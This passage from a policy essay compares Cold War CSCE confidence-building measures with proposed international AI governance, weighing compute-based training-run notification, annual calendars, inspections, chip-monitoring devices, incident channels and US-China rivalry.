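A notification threshold is the easiest part to draft. States could give notice of any training run that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's SB-53 already applies to models above that figure, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. Deciding what counts as a single run is harder. Developers train a model in several stages and may use one model to produce training material for another, so they could split the work to stay below the threshold, as armies split exercises. The threshold would also become outdated much faster than the Vienna Document's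 did. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match a model at today's threshold with one-eighth of the computation, and would not have to notify anyone.

The 42-day notice period would work badly. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so the company would wait longer to start the run than it would take to finish it. A six-week delay might be acceptable for the largest runs, but for smaller ones it would act more like a constraining provision than a notification rule.

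Under an annual calendar, each state would list the following year's training runs by 15 November. Companies plan data centres years ahead, so a calendar of new sites would be feasible. They are much less likely to know which runs they will start next September, because that depends on experiments they have not done. Later additions to the calendar, which the states at Stockholm promised to keep to a minimum for military activities, would probably outnumber the original entries.

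Two officers with binoculars could watch a division cross a river during a manoeuvre, but in a data centre they would see only racks of equipment. To learn anything useful, they would have to watch the safety tests and talk to the researchers. That would require specialists, and a specialist able to judge the work could also take the method back to their own country. Embedded evaluators bound to confidentiality would reduce this problem, provided that every state accepted the same evaluators.

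Inspection on request is the CSCE measure that transfers least well to AI. A commander cannot easily hide several hundred tanks in the 36 hours before inspectors arrive, but a company can stop a computation and move its files to another site much faster. Inspectors would find the chips but could not tell what the chips had been computing the day before. They would need records that the host could not alter, which is why Baker and colleagues give so much attention to devices attached to chips.

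The Stockholm inspection quotas applied to each country's territory, regardless of whose forces were there. The same approach would solve part of the problem for AI, because companies rent computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Inspectors could visit the rented data centres if the host countries joined the agreement, but they would not know where to look for the smuggled chips.

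A milestone in the automation of AI research would be even harder to give notice of. States could agree, for instance, to report when AI systems did half of a developer's research without human direction. But there is no agreed unit for measuring research, only the company could do the measuring, and it might recognise the date only afterwards. In that case, neither advance notice nor an annual calendar would make sense. Staff interviews and protected whistleblowers would be more useful here than satellite images or chip counts.

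### Rivalry, crisis and speed

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, doubts that Washington and Beijing can go much further. The United States leads in AI, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and the modest results of September may be nearly the most the relationship allows. But he also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. The CSCE supports this more hopeful point. NATO and Warsaw Pact governments exchanged notices during an arms race, and the notices did not limit their weapons. Incident reports could likewise leave the AI race untouched. McGuire's doubt applies more strongly to notice of training runs, because it would reveal how the race was going.

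A second worry is that either side would close the channel in a crisis, as Russia shut out inspectors before invading Ukraine in 2022. Triolo believes an incident channel could remain useful when tension rises, but would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. A record of routine use before a crisis would also partly address the worry. If a government that had answered promptly in the past stayed silent after its neighbour's hospitals failed, the neighbour would have a reason for suspicion. The CSCE measures had such a record by 1980, but the AI channel does not have one yet.

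AI developers can replace their leading models within months, so rules negotiated at the CSCE's pace would describe systems that no longer existed. The CSCE states took eleven years to get from voluntary notices to inspections, but most of that time was lost to political deadlock rather than spent on technical work. Once Washington and Moscow had agreed on an outline in September 1985, the 35 states needed only a year to finish the Stockholm Document. Much of its content had been proposed as early as the Belgrade meeting.

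AI negotiators have no comparable stock of tested ideas, so they could not move as fast even if their leaders told them to. They could begin to build one by trying out definitions of an incident, joint tests of models and devices for monitoring chips before making any of them binding. Three years after the Final Act, the CSCE states had held one follow-up meeting and adopted no new military measures, so by that timetable it is also too early to call the summits a failure.
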